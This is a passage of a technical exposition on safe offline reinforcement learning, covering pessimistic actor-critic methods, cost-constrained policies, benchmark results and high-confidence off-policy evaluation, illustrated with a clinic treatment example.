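| Error | of order 1/√n + β/n | of order n^(−1/3) |

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two errors. Making π look worse can lower L by at most order V_max, so the critic's squared Bellman error can be of order V_max/β, and its square root of order 1/√β. The sampling error grows like β/n. The two errors are equal when β is n^(2/3), and both are then n^(−1/3).

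### ATAC on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested a neural-network version on simulated robots. On one log of a hopping robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range of β. For each result, the researchers ran nine saved versions of the policy in the test environment and reported the best one.

The results are less reassuring when every tested β is included. Cheng and colleagues pooled policies from most of each of ten training runs, across all values of β. Excluding eight logs that involve human demonstrations, the median policy beat the behaviour policy on 11 of 16 logs. On one log of a walking robot, the median policy scored about 4.5 times as high as the behaviour policy, but at least 30% of the policies lost nearly all of the behaviour policy's score. Some of these policies had not finished training, and some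 came from poor settings of β.

On the eight logs with human demonstrations or imitations of them, ATAC did not beat the behaviour policy even at its best β, and neither did any competing method. In a task with a pen, the demonstrations scored 207.8 and ATAC's best version scored 79.3. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Π did not contain the behaviour policy, because people's actions can depend on more than the current state. The clinic has the same problem if a doctor remembers and acts on a side effect from last year that the state leaves out.

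The algorithm in the proofs also updates and mixes its policies as PSPI does, while the program trains by ordinary gradient steps, which have no comparable guarantee for neural networks, and returns a single policy. The program also replaces the Bellman error with a blend of two approximations, because the usual one diverged in tests and the other gave poor policies.

Cheng and colleagues suggest tuning β by starting at zero and raising it until performance drops. The clinic would have to treat patients with a new policy at each step, and it would notice that β was too high only after some of them had done worse.

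### A faster rate with importance weights

*Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao, 2023) proves that ATAC's slow rate does occur on some problems. With the recommended β, its regret on these problems is of order n^(−1/3) with at least constant probability, even if F is complete and contains every policy's value function. Halving an error of this order takes eight times as many records, compared with four times at a rate of n^(−1/2).

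Their method, A-Crab, replaces the squared Bellman error with

R(π,f) = max_{w∈W} |E_μ[w(s,a)b(s,a)]|

where W is a class of weight functions. The two Bellman averages in the identity above are both weighted averages over the log, with weights 1 and d^π/μ. If W contains both, their difference is at most 2R(π̂,f). With β = 2, the critic minimises L + 2R, and Q^π̂ has R = 0, so

2R(π̂,f) + L(π̂,f) − L(π̂,Q^π̂) ≤ 0

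Apart from optimisation error, the only remaining error is sampling error of order n^(−1/2), so there is no trade-off to balance in choosing β. A single value of β, fixed before anyone sees the data, therefore gives both guarantees. The improvement guarantee holds for other values too, as long as β grows more slowly than √n. Estimating an average Bellman error also needs no second sample of the next state and no variance correction, so Zhu and colleagues can drop the completeness assumption.

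The class W must contain d^π/μ for the policy π that the learner wants to match, and it is as hard to choose as the earlier class of density ratios. The improvement guarantee only requires W to contain the constant weight 1, which is easy to include.

In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues let W contain every function with values between 0 and a cap, and tried eight caps. Weights this flexible can single out individual records, so random variation in the next state counts as Bellman error again. The researchers also added the squared error back because the combination worked better. On several walking-robot logs, this version scored higher than ATAC and varied less between runs, but the theorem does not cover it. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to cost limits.

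### Improving on a policy that is not in the log

A hospital may want to improve on a national guideline that its own doctors never followed. ATAC cannot guarantee this, because it always compares the new policy with the one that generated the log. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction by using models of the environment. It keeps every model in its class that fits the log to within a tolerance α, then applies the criterion of Petrik and colleagues, replacing the baseline with any *reference policy* π_ref in Π. As before, if the true environment is among the models it keeps, the new policy is at least as good as the reference, with no slack. This guarantee still holds if α is larger than necessary, and the log need not cover the reference.

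Near-optimality does need that coverage. The regret against a policy π is at most of order

(√C(π) + √C(π_ref)) (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(log(|M|/δ)/n)

where |M| is the number of candidate models. (A smaller coefficient based on model errors can replace C.) The bound also requires a well-chosen α.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of five cells. The learner starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The logged data contain only moves to the left, but the reference policy always goes right. An absolutely pessimistic learner goes left, since the data contain no other reward. ARMOR includes a model in which the right end has a high reward. Under that model, any policy that goes left would do worse than the reference policy, so ARMOR goes right.

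By the same reasoning, the learner would go right even if the right end gave no reward. It would then match the reference but do worse than the logged policy. The guarantee is therefore weak protection when the reference is untested, and a hospital that uses a guideline as its reference relies on evidence for the guideline from elsewhere.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR on 14 logs, using a reference policy that imitated an expert and often took actions missing from the log. They report that ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 and better on five. "No worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which does not rule out a loss. They built the learned policy by adding a correction to the reference, which made it easier to keep the two close. They warn that the guarantee fails if the search for the worst model stops too early, and that settings other than the degree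 of pessimism still need tuning.

### When the function class is wrong

Suppose a high dose is toxic, but every function in F values it at least one point above a low dose. The critic then cannot choose a function that rates the high dose as worse, so ATAC gives every patient the high dose at every β, including β = 0, where it was supposed to copy the doctors. Both guarantees fail, and collecting more records does not fix this.

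Smaller errors in F weaken the guarantees less. If ε measures how far F is from containing the true value functions, ATAC's bounds gain terms of order √ε and βε. Neither term shrinks as the dataset grows, and the second grows if β increases with n, as near-optimality requires. The bounds for A-Crab and ARMOR also gain an error term when their classes are misspecified.

### Tuning, data or principle

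If the classes are right and the log covers the optimal policy, the two promises do not conflict in principle. A finite log still forces a compromise on ATAC. With a million records, and every other factor in the bounds set to 1, the errors are roughly:

| β | Shortfall from the optimal policy | Possible loss against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
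| 100,000 | 0.104 | 0.101 |

A clinic that cares most about the baseline guarantee would choose 1,000 over 10,000 and accept a somewhat weaker near-optimality guarantee. With enough records, the values in both columns become as small as one likes. A-Crab avoids this tradeoff if someone can supply the right weights.

If the log does not cover the optimal policy, the two guarantees conflict in principle. Relative pessimism then guarantees improvement on the baseline and, under the stronger assumptions, performance close to that of the best covered policy. These guarantees don't address whether the clinic should risk trying something outside the log. Xie and colleagues prove that running ARMOR again with its own output as the reference gives no further guaranteed improvement.

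In the earlier choice between two treatments, the no-loss and regret criteria led to different decisions because the data included only 20 cases of the other treatment. Another million records of the current treatment would not resolve this difference.

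## Limits on harm as a separate requirement

Return, regret and loss against current practice all measure how well a policy does. A limit on harm instead rules out policies that exceed it, however well they perform otherwise. The standard formulation is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the aim is to maximise the return J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ, where J_c(π) measures harm and κ is the limit.

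In the two-treatment example, suppose further trials confirm that the rival succeeds in 75% of cases and the current treatment in 60%, but the rival causes a severe fainting episode in 4% of patients and the current treatment in 1%. The clinic accepts at most 2%. Giving every patient the rival would pass any test of improvement but break the limit. The best permitted policy gives the rival to a random third of patients, which raises the success rate to 65% and the fainting rate to the 2% limit. The best policy under a limit may therefore have to choose at random, whereas without a limit there is always an optimal policy that takes a single action in each state.

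SPIBB's fallback on current practice does not guarantee that a limit on harm is met. If the current treatment caused fainting in 3% of patients and the limit were lower, copying that treatment would exceed it.

### What the limit applies to

A limit on *average cost* applies to patients as a group, so it can be met even when some of them have very high costs. If 80% of patients have a cost of 0 and 20% have a cost of 100, the average is 20. This meets a limit of 25, although one patient in five has a cost four times the limit. Applying the limit to *each patient's trajectory* would rule this out. When outcomes are partly random, it is more realistic to limit the share of patients whose cost exceeds 25.

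A limit on expected cost in *each state* protects identifiable groups. *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization* (Amani and Yang, 2021) requires the expected cost of the next action to be at most τ in every state at every step. With H steps and τ = κ/H, the expected total cost is then at most κ. The reverse is not true, because a policy can keep the expected total below κ even if most of the harm falls on frail patients.

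A stricter kind of state limit covers the whole future. FOCAL, the algorithm in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, treats a state as feasible if some policy can avoid every later violation. It assigns −1 to states with zero cost and 25 to all others, and estimates the largest value that a patient will reach from a given state onward. It seeks reward in feasible states and tries only to reduce violations in the others.

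Taken literally, the requirement would make no state in the clinic feasible, because every drug carries some risk of fainting. In practice, the algorithm averages over random outcomes. If p is the chance of ever reaching a violation, the estimate is about 25p − (1 − p) when γ is close to 1. This is zero or less when p is at most 1/26, so the constant 25 means that the method tolerates a risk of up to about 3.8%.

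### Two bounds in opposite directions

A cautious clinic uses the lower end of the interval for reward, where the dangerous error is an overestimate, and the upper end for cost, where the dangerous error is an underestimate. The lower end of the cost interval is 0 for a drug that nobody has tried, so if the clinic used it, every such drug would pass.

Showing that a harm is rare takes a lot of data. If none of 50 patients on a drug fainted, the estimated rate is 0, but the 95% upper bound is 5.8%. To show that the rate is below 2%, the clinic would need 149 patients, none of whom fainted.

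Amani and Yang's algorithm uses both bounds, so they call it *doubly pessimistic*. It works backwards from the last visit to the first and does the following in each state:

1. It estimates the cost of each action and adds the half-width B(s,a) of a confidence interval, which gives an upper bound u(s,a).
2. It keeps every way of choosing among the actions, including random ones, for which the average of u is at most τ.
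3. It computes a lower bound on each action's value, as VI-LCB and PEVI do.
4. Among the choices it has kept, it takes the one with the highest average lower bound.

Suppose τ is 2% and the clinic has three treatments:

| Treatment | Success, estimate | Success, lower bound | Fainting, estimate | Fainting, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 59% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
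| C | 80% | 70% | 1.2% | 3.8% |

Treatment C has the highest success rate by either measure. Its estimated fainting rate is within the limit, but the upper bound on that rate is above it, so the algorithm cannot give C to everyone. The best policy that meets the limit gives B to 90% of patients and C to 10%. The average upper bound is then exactly 2%, and the lower bound on success is 65.5%. The limit holds on average across patients in this state, but those who receive C may face a higher risk.

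With probability at least 1 − δ, u is at least the true cost of every action, so any choice whose average u is at most τ also has a true expected cost of at most τ. This proves safety without assuming coverage, but if the log is poor, fewer choices will have an average u of at most τ.

The reward guarantee is weaker than PEVI's because the best safe policy π* may fail the test. Its true cost is at most τ, but its upper bound can be as high as τ + 2B. Amani and Yang assume that the clinic knows a safe policy π₀ with an expected cost of at most τ₀, which is below τ. Ignoring uncertainty about π₀ itself, mixing it with π* passes the test once π₀ has a share of 2B/(τ − τ₀ + 2B). Each such mixture can lose up to H, the largest possible return when rewards are at most 1. This explains the multiplier in their bound on the loss:

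α = 2 + 2H/(τ − τ₀)

With ten visits, τ = 0.1 and τ₀ = 0.05, the multiplier α is 402, compared with 2 for PEVI. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of records, so reaching the same guaranteed loss takes about 40,000 times as many records as with PEVI. The penalties must also be small along the paths of both π* and π₀, so the log must cover the known safe policy π₀ as well as π*.

### When nothing passes

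In Amani and Yang's method, the set of permitted choices is never empty, because the algorithm adds π₀ to it without testing it. They suggest using a company's present strategy as π₀, or a policy that does little harm and perhaps earns little reward. For the clinic, this might be the lowest dose of the mildest drug. Without such a policy, the set can be empty. When it is, FOCAL looks for the least harmful action, which is sensible for a patient already in danger but does not guarantee that the limit holds.

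A method can also decline to certify its result. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) describes a method that selects safe trajectories from the log and trains a policy to imitate them. A model scores every trajectory after learning from pairs of short clips, each pair labelled only with which clip is safer. The method then draws 200 trajectories at random, checks whether each exceeded its cost budget, and uses the results to test how far down the ranking the selection can extend. The probability that it certifies a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe is at most 10%. If even the strictest threshold fails the test, the method reports that it cannot certify any selection and returns a cautious one without a certificate.

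The method certified a selection of training data on only four of 15 simulated tasks. The certificate also covers only the data, not the policy trained on it. On a swimming robot, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the policy trained to imitate the selected data had an average cost of 59, against a limit of 20.

### More reward without more harm

Wei and colleagues extend relative pessimism to costs. Their algorithm, WSAC, trains one critic that understates the new policy's advantage in reward over the baseline, and another that overstates its additional cost. With L as defined for ATAC, and f_r and f_c for the two critics' functions, the actor maximises

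L(π,f_r) − λ max(L(π,f_c), 0)

The penalty applies only if the new policy's estimated cost exceeds the baseline's. Suppose the log contains unlimited data and the function classes contain the true reward and cost values of every policy. As with ATAC, the baseline then scores 0, so the chosen policy scores at least 0 and its true return is no lower than the baseline's. Because its score is at least 0, its estimated additional cost is at most L(π,f_r)/λ. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the advantage per step is at most 1, so the average cost per step rises by at most 1/λ.

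With λ = 100, this allows one more fainting episode per hundred patient-months. If current practice causes half an episode per hundred, the rate could triple. A larger λ tightens the guarantee, but with the usual update rule the optimisation error grows in proportion to λ, so a λ ten times as large needs about a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same error.

With n records, both guarantees hold up to an error of order 1/√n. Like A-Crab, WSAC needs coverage only of the policy it competes with, and a class of weights that contains d^π/μ for that policy. It does not need completeness. Earlier guarantees for constrained offline learning required coverage of all policies, which would mean having records of every dangerous action. Those methods adjust the multiplier λ during training according to the estimated cost of each intermediate policy, so they need a reliable estimate for every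 such policy. Wei and colleagues, who fix λ in advance, conjecture that methods that adjust it during training cannot avoid the all-policy requirement.

The theorem also allows any other reference policy that the weights cover. If the reference is the best safe policy, the result is near-optimal. But the algorithm takes the reference as an input, so the clinic would already need to have that policy. If the clinic has only its current practice, the theorem guarantees at least as much reward as that practice earns, at about the same level of harm, even if that level is above κ.

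### Shielding an unsafe baseline

Galesloot and colleagues use a *shield*, a list of permitted actions for each state, to remove dangerous actions from the baseline before they try to improve it. Their method requires knowing in advance which states are unsafe, which states count as success, and which transitions are possible. It estimates the transition probabilities from the log and puts an interval around each one.

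For every action, the method computes the probability of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. It assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield permits an action if this probability is above 1 − θ. Where the baseline takes a forbidden action, the method divides that action's probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then improves the shielded baseline as usual, falling back on it where there are few records.

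With high probability, every action the shield permits has a continuation that stays safe with probability at least 1 − θ. This does not limit the learned policy's total risk to θ, because the shield does not count risks already taken. If θ is 0.2, for example, the shield permits an action that has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise leads to a state from which a safe path exists. A policy that takes such an action ten times in a row has a 65% chance of disaster.

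If no action in a state passes, the method permits the one closest to the threshold and others nearly as good, but it then has no guarantee in that state. This can easily happen with small logs. In a process with 800 possible transitions and an allowed error of 10%, ten records of an action give intervals of plus or minus 70 percentage points. Narrowing them to plus or minus 5 points takes about 1,900 records of every action in every state. With small logs, the shield must therefore rely mostly on what its users already know about unsafe states and possible transitions.

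That knowledge helped in the experiments. Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four problems, the largest a maze game with about 118,000 states. On small logs, shielded SPIBB outperformed ordinary SPIBB, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the maze, the worst runs of shielded SPIBB were better than the average run without a shield at every log size. On large logs, the two methods mostly performed alike.

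The evidence on safety is indirect. Unsafe states carry negative rewards in all four problems, and the researchers checked whether the average return stayed above zero, which it did in three. The average can be positive despite some disasters if successes outweigh them. On some problems, the shielded baseline also got worse as the log grew, because narrower intervals let more risky actions pass a fixed threshold.

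### How often the limits hold in tests

Researchers have tested most of the recent methods on DSRL, a collection of logs from simulated robots and vehicles that assigns a cost to each unsafe event. They usually scale reward so that the lowest recorded return in a task scores 0 and the highest scores 1. The cost score is usually the average cost per episode divided by the limit, so a policy passes if it scores at most 1.

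*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) compares nine methods on eight tasks with a strict limit of 5. The averages below are over the eight tasks.

| Method | Approach | Limits met | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | adjusts a price on cost during training | 8 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CAPS | switches between policies trained in advance | 6 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
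| FISOR | aims for no violation in any state | 6 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| CPQ | treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 5 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| CCAC | learns one policy for many limits | 4 | 0.59 | 6.59 |
| CDT | predicts actions from a target reward and cost | 2 | 0.61 | 2.07 |
| COptiDICE | reweights the log subject to the limit | 1 | 0.55 | 8.80 |
| BC-Safe | imitates trajectories within the limit | 1 | 0.46 | 2.03 |
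| BEAR-Lag | adds a price on cost to an older method | 1 | 0.46 | 14.54 |

The two methods with the highest rewards broke the limit on at least half of the tasks. Averages across tasks can hide serious failures. CAPS, for example, has an average cost just below 1 even though it broke two limits, one by a factor of 5.7.

Chemingui and colleagues propose O3SRL, which replaces the reward r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ). It trains an ordinary offline algorithm for a few steps, then picks a new penalty weight λ from five values according to how well each has worked. Their theorem applies to an average of all the policies from training, but the program returns only the last one.

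More methods stay within standard cost limits than within the strict one. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 28 tasks, averaged over three limits for each. FISOR met the limit on all 28, with an average reward of 0.34 and a cost of 0.07. The paper's own method, LSPC-O, also met it on all 28 but used more of the permitted cost, with a reward of 0.54 and a cost of 0.26. BC-Safe met it on 24. On the eight tasks in the table above, BC-Safe met the standard limit on six, compared with one under the strict limit.

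Results from 2026 vary in the same way. FOCAL met the limit on every task its developers tested. *DexDICE* (2026), which learns by imitation from ten high-reward trajectories, ten safe trajectories and the unlabelled log, met 31 of 38 limits. Haroon and Fleming's policies met 12 of 15. BC-Safe, which needs a label for every trajectory, also met 12, and CDT met five.

Meeting a limit on harm can greatly reduce reward. In Haroon and Fleming's tests on a simulated running robot, imitating the whole log earned a reward of 2,596 at a cost of 106, while their method earned 2,124 at a cost of 3. On a navigation task with buttons, the reward fell from 7.45 to −0.10 as the cost fell from 51 to 14, so the robot became safe by no longer making progress on the task. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes this kind of loss to the safe part of a log being small and often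 lacking high-reward behaviour.

The pass counts also overstate how safe a single policy would be. On a task with a flying drone, O3SRL passed with an average cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18 across three training runs. These figures are possible only if two runs had costs near zero and the third had a cost about twice the limit. Someone who trained only one policy would have had a one in three chance of getting the unsafe one.

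A policy that passes can still exceed the budget in many individual episodes, because the score is an average over episodes. Haroon and Fleming pooled episodes from all 15 tasks and reported that 22% exceeded the budget with their method, compared with 63% with imitation of the whole log. Some published scores also depend on information that an offline learner would not have. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that an earlier study tested its policy in the simulator every 20,000 steps and reported the best version.

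Changing the logged data sometimes works better than lowering the target cost. On eight navigation tasks, CDT exceeded the cost limit even when Haroon and Fleming set its target to a fifth of that limit. When they trained it only on certified selections from the log, all 36 runs on the four certified tasks stayed within the limit. These included runs on two navigation tasks where CDT had previously exceeded the limit by nearly half.

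### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

Offline algorithms can learn safe behaviour from some logs without cost labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, including ATAC, PSPI and conservative Q-learning. On several logs of a hopping robot, the policies ATAC trained on these altered rewards moved forward well and stayed upright longer than the policy that had produced the log. Some did better than policies trained on the true rewards.

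Li and colleagues explain this by two conditions that must hold together. The first is that the method is sufficiently pessimistic. Such a method gives a very low value to anything outside the log, so it favours policies that can stay inside the log for a long time. They prove that, whatever rewards it receives, it approximately solves a constrained problem in which the constraint limits departures from the log. The second condition is that long trajectories in the log come from good behaviour. The hopping robot's records stop when it falls, so the only way to remain among recorded situations is to keep hopping.

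Suppose a reversed reward gives the robot −0.5 for every step it stays upright. At γ = 0.99, staying upright forever is worth −50. If rewards can be as low as −1, a pessimistic method may assign a value of −100 to anything outside the data, so the robot still does better to stay upright. This result depends on how the log represents a fall. Li and colleagues removed the final records that mark a fall, so falling looked like leaving the data. If the log had shown a fall as an ending with no further rewards, its value would have been 0, and falling immediately would have been the best policy.

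By the same reasoning, if the log contains only safe states and some policy can stay among them, a policy learned by a sufficiently pessimistic method will rarely leave them. To test this, Li and colleagues deleted every record with a non-zero safety cost from a set of safety benchmarks and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The resulting policies did about as well as the best specialised method for each task, and their costs were generally low. The exceptions were tasks in which a robot has to circle within a boundary, where the specialised methods also did poorly.

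The effect disappears when surviving does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. For example, every trajectory of one running robot lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and algorithms trained with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the logged behaviour in most cases. Logs that mix many policies also gave poor results, because they contain many ways to stay within the data. Broader coverage can therefore hurt a learner with the wrong rewards, even though it helps one with the right rewards. Conservative Q-learning failed on almost every log of a walking robot, which suggests that its form of pessimism was too weak there.

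Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a log can also favor harmful actions. A pessimistic learner will tend to avoid treatments that cause severe reactions if patients leave the clinic's records after having one. But if patients leave the records when they recover, the learner may prefer treatments that keep them ill, unless the clinic records recovery as a lasting state.

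## Checking a policy before it is used

Most of the guarantees so far depend on coverage or on a suitable function class, and a clinic cannot confirm either from its log. It can, however, hold out part of the log and use it to estimate the return of the policy a method learns from the rest. In supervised learning, a team can similarly estimate how often a classifier will mislabel new images by counting its mistakes on images kept out of training, without assuming anything about how the classifier works. The clinic's task is harder because its held-out records show what happened under the doctors' policy rather than the learned policy, so it needs off-policy evaluation.

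### Reweighting what the doctors did

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to records that the new policy would produce more often than the doctors did. Suppose the held-out records contain 100 uncontrolled patients. Doctors raised the dose for 50 of them, and 25 came under control. They left treatment unchanged for the other 50, and 10 came under control. The new policy would raise the dose for 80% of such patients and leave treatment unchanged for the rest. Each record gets the weight π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a raised dose and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for unchanged treatment. The estimated share of patients who come under control under the new policy is (25 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.4)/100, or 44%, compared with 35% under the doctors.

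For a patient's whole history, the weights of the separate visits multiply:

Ĵ(π) = average over histories of [Π_t π(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t)] × Σ_t γ^t r_t

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the patient's responses. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the estimate is right on average without a value function. This requires coverage, meaning that the doctors sometimes take every action that π might take in the same state. Otherwise, some histories that π could produce are missing from the data and, if rewards are at least 0, the estimate is too low on average. For a clinic that wants a lower bound, an underestimate is less dangerous than an overestimate.

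However, this estimate can have high variance. In the earlier problem with one state and two actions logged at random, a policy that always takes the same action has a concentrability of 2. Over 20 steps, a history that matches this policy has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and all other histories have a weight of 0. With 10,000 histories per log, 99% of logs contain no match, so the estimated return is 0. Most of the other logs contain one match, and the estimate is about 105 times that history's return. These errors average out over many logs, but the clinic can't average them out because it has only one log.

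Jiang and Xie call this the *curse of horizon*. If the new policy makes no action more than C_A times as likely as the doctors do, they bound the error by

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ V_max √(C_A^H log(1/δ)/n)

where H is the number of steps and n the number of histories. They add that common refinements, such as dividing by the sum of the weights, have much the same dependence on H. The bound is harmless for small changes. With C_A = 1.05 and 20 visits, C_A^H is only 2.7. It is also harmless for single decisions, where companies use importance sampling routinely.

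### Fitted-Q evaluation as a check

Fitted-Q evaluation avoids the exponential growth because it uses single steps instead of whole histories. In the same one-state problem, 10,000 histories contain about 100,000 records of each action. If each step's reward is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, the 20-step return is 10, and the method estimates it to within about 0.03.

With one state and a separate value for each action, the function class is automatically complete. In a realistic problem, completeness is an assumption, and if it fails, the estimates can diverge even with unlimited data. Held-out records don't protect against this, because the error comes from the function class, not the sample. The method also gives no interval that the clinic could use as a safety test, since the known error bound contains C(π).

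An off-policy evaluator also has settings, such as its network's size and learning rate. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask how to tune these settings when the evaluator is itself used to tune the learner. In preliminary work, they found that fitted-Q evaluation often diverged on policies trained with conservative Q-learning.

### A test that can refuse

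Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a complete procedure on importance sampling. The clinic chooses a minimum return ρ, for example that of current practice, and an error probability δ. The procedure then does the following:

1. It puts a fifth of the histories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to find one candidate policy.
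3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. If the bound is at least ρ, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The test histories had no part in choosing the candidate, so the proof can treat the candidate as a fixed policy. If its true return is at least ρ, returning it is not a mistake. If its true return is below ρ, the procedure returns it only when the lower bound exceeds the true return, which happens with probability at most δ.

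The number of test patients needed depends on the bound used. In the example of 100 patients, the policy that raises the dose for 80% has an estimated success rate 9 points above current practice. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of this size is enough to pass the check once there are about 470 test patients. A t-test needs only about 155, but it assumes that the average of the weighted outcomes is normally distributed.

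For long histories, Thomas and colleagues use a stricter bound from their *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). It caps very large weighted returns, which limits the influence of any single history. Capping can only lower the mean of the weighted returns, so the bound stays valid. Thomas and colleagues also tried a t-test and a *bootstrap*, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the log.

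In a standard test problem where an underpowered car must get out of a valley, no change passed the strict bound with 50 histories, but some did with 900. Only 400 were needed when the search also limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. With the bootstrap, changes sometimes passed with 50 histories. In the car problem, a bad policy passed in fewer than 0.6% of cases under every version, below the allowed 5%, and none passed in the two other test problems.

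With 5,000 histories, the procedure found an optimal policy for the car, but the test could not certify it as optimal. Certifying optimality requires an upper bound on the return of every other policy, including those the log doesn't cover. Suppose a candidate treatment succeeds in at least 62% of cases, current practice succeeds in 60%, and nobody has tried a third drug. The clinic can certify that the candidate is better than current practice. But the third drug might always succeed, so the clinic can only certify that the candidate's regret is at most 38 percentage points. More test records of the first two treatments will hardly lower that bound.

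The error probability δ limits how often the procedure returns a bad policy, but a large share of the policies it returns can still be bad. Suppose 100 clinics run it with δ = 0.05. In 90 of them, the candidate is slightly worse than current practice and passes 5% of the time. In the other ten, it is better and passes half the time. On average, 4.5 bad policies and 5 good ones pass, so nearly half of the approved policies are worse than what they replace. A clinic can reduce this risk by testing only candidates it already has good reason to think are better than current practice.

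### Letting the user define harm

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend the procedure from low returns to any harm that the user can measure. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns, and g a measure of harm that is positive when the policy is unacceptable. A user can set several such conditions, each with its own δ. The user has to recognise harm in a patient's history but doesn't need to know which policies cause it. The algorithm's designer has to make sure that the condition holds, usually with the same split and test. If the test relies on an approximation such as the t-test, the algorithm is only *quasi-Seldonian*.

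One test of a Seldonian algorithm used simulated insulin dosing, where too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. An ordinary algorithm, which picked the policy with the highest importance-sampling estimate, often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with between one and five months of data. Its safety condition compares the new policy's harm with the initial policy's, so it protects patients from an increase in harm but does not enforce an absolute limit.

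### Testing many candidates on the same records

The proof fails if the clinic tests several policies on the same data and deploys one that passes. With two policies, the probability of approving a bad one can reach 2δ. If 20 policies are all slightly worse than current practice and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The clinic makes the same mistake if its policy fails and it adjusts a setting, retrains and tests again on the same patients' data.

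If the clinic knows the number of candidates in advance, it can divide δ among them. Under Hoeffding's inequality, testing 1,000 policies at an overall δ of 0.05 takes only 3.3 times as many records as testing one. A search over continuous settings has no fixed number of candidates, so Thomas and colleagues test a single one.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also describes a version that deploys each approved policy, collects new histories and repeats the procedure. The paper gave the probability of approving a bad policy in k rounds as at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, so for ten rounds at δ = 0.05 the limit is 50% rather than 10%. The version used in the experiments also reuses old test histories, which may have influenced later candidates. The paper justifies this small violation on the grounds that the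 larger test set makes the bound much tighter.

### When the doctors knew more than the log

An unrecorded factor that affects both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes is a *hidden confounder*, and it can make the test approve a harmful policy. In the earlier example, that factor was frailty. Suppose half of the patients are frail and doctors choose between a gentle and a standard drug:

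| | Recover with the gentle drug | Recover with the standard drug | Share given the gentle drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Other patients | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| All patients, as the log shows them | 44% | 66% | 50% |

The gentle drug is 10 points better for everybody, but it looks 22 points worse in the log. Always giving the standard drug has an estimated recovery rate of 66%, compared with 55% under current practice. With 4,000 test patients, the lower bound from a t-test is about 64%, so the policy passes the check. Its true recovery rate is 50%, which is 5 points below current practice.

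Holding out data doesn't help, because the held-out records have the same distortion. No analysis of the log alone can detect the problem, because a clinic with no frail patients, where the standard drug really cures 66% and the gentle drug 44%, would produce the same records. Fitted-Q evaluation fails in the same way, since it learns from the same averages.

The error comes from the weights. Judging from the log, every patient had a 50% chance of getting the standard drug, but the true chance was 10% for frail patients and 90% for the others. If each record included the probability that the doctor actually used, the weights would be 10 and 1.1, and the estimate would be the correct 50%. Thomas and colleagues require this kind of log, in which every history is recorded with the policy that produced it. A computer that chooses actions with known probabilities can provide one, but doctors'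 prescriptions usually come without probabilities. An analyst who estimates those probabilities from the recorded state gets the same incorrect 50% chance for every patient.

Even a log with correct probabilities describes only the past. Thomas and colleagues assume that patients and their responses will not change, and warn that the guarantee becomes approximate if they do.

### Choosing between two value functions

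A deep-learning method may have a dozen settings, and a team has to choose among the policies or value functions that different settings produce. In supervised learning, the team would pick the model with the smallest error on held-out data. Jiang and Xie point out that no method this simple works for value functions, even when there are only two candidates and one is exactly right.

Suppose treatment at a first visit leads to recovery half of the time. A recovered patient earns a reward of 10 at the second visit, any other patient earns 0, and γ = 0.9. The log contains equally many first and second visits. A natural score is the average squared difference between a candidate's value for a record and the target r + γf(s′,a′):

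| | First visit | Second visit, recovered | Second visit, not recovered | Average squared error |
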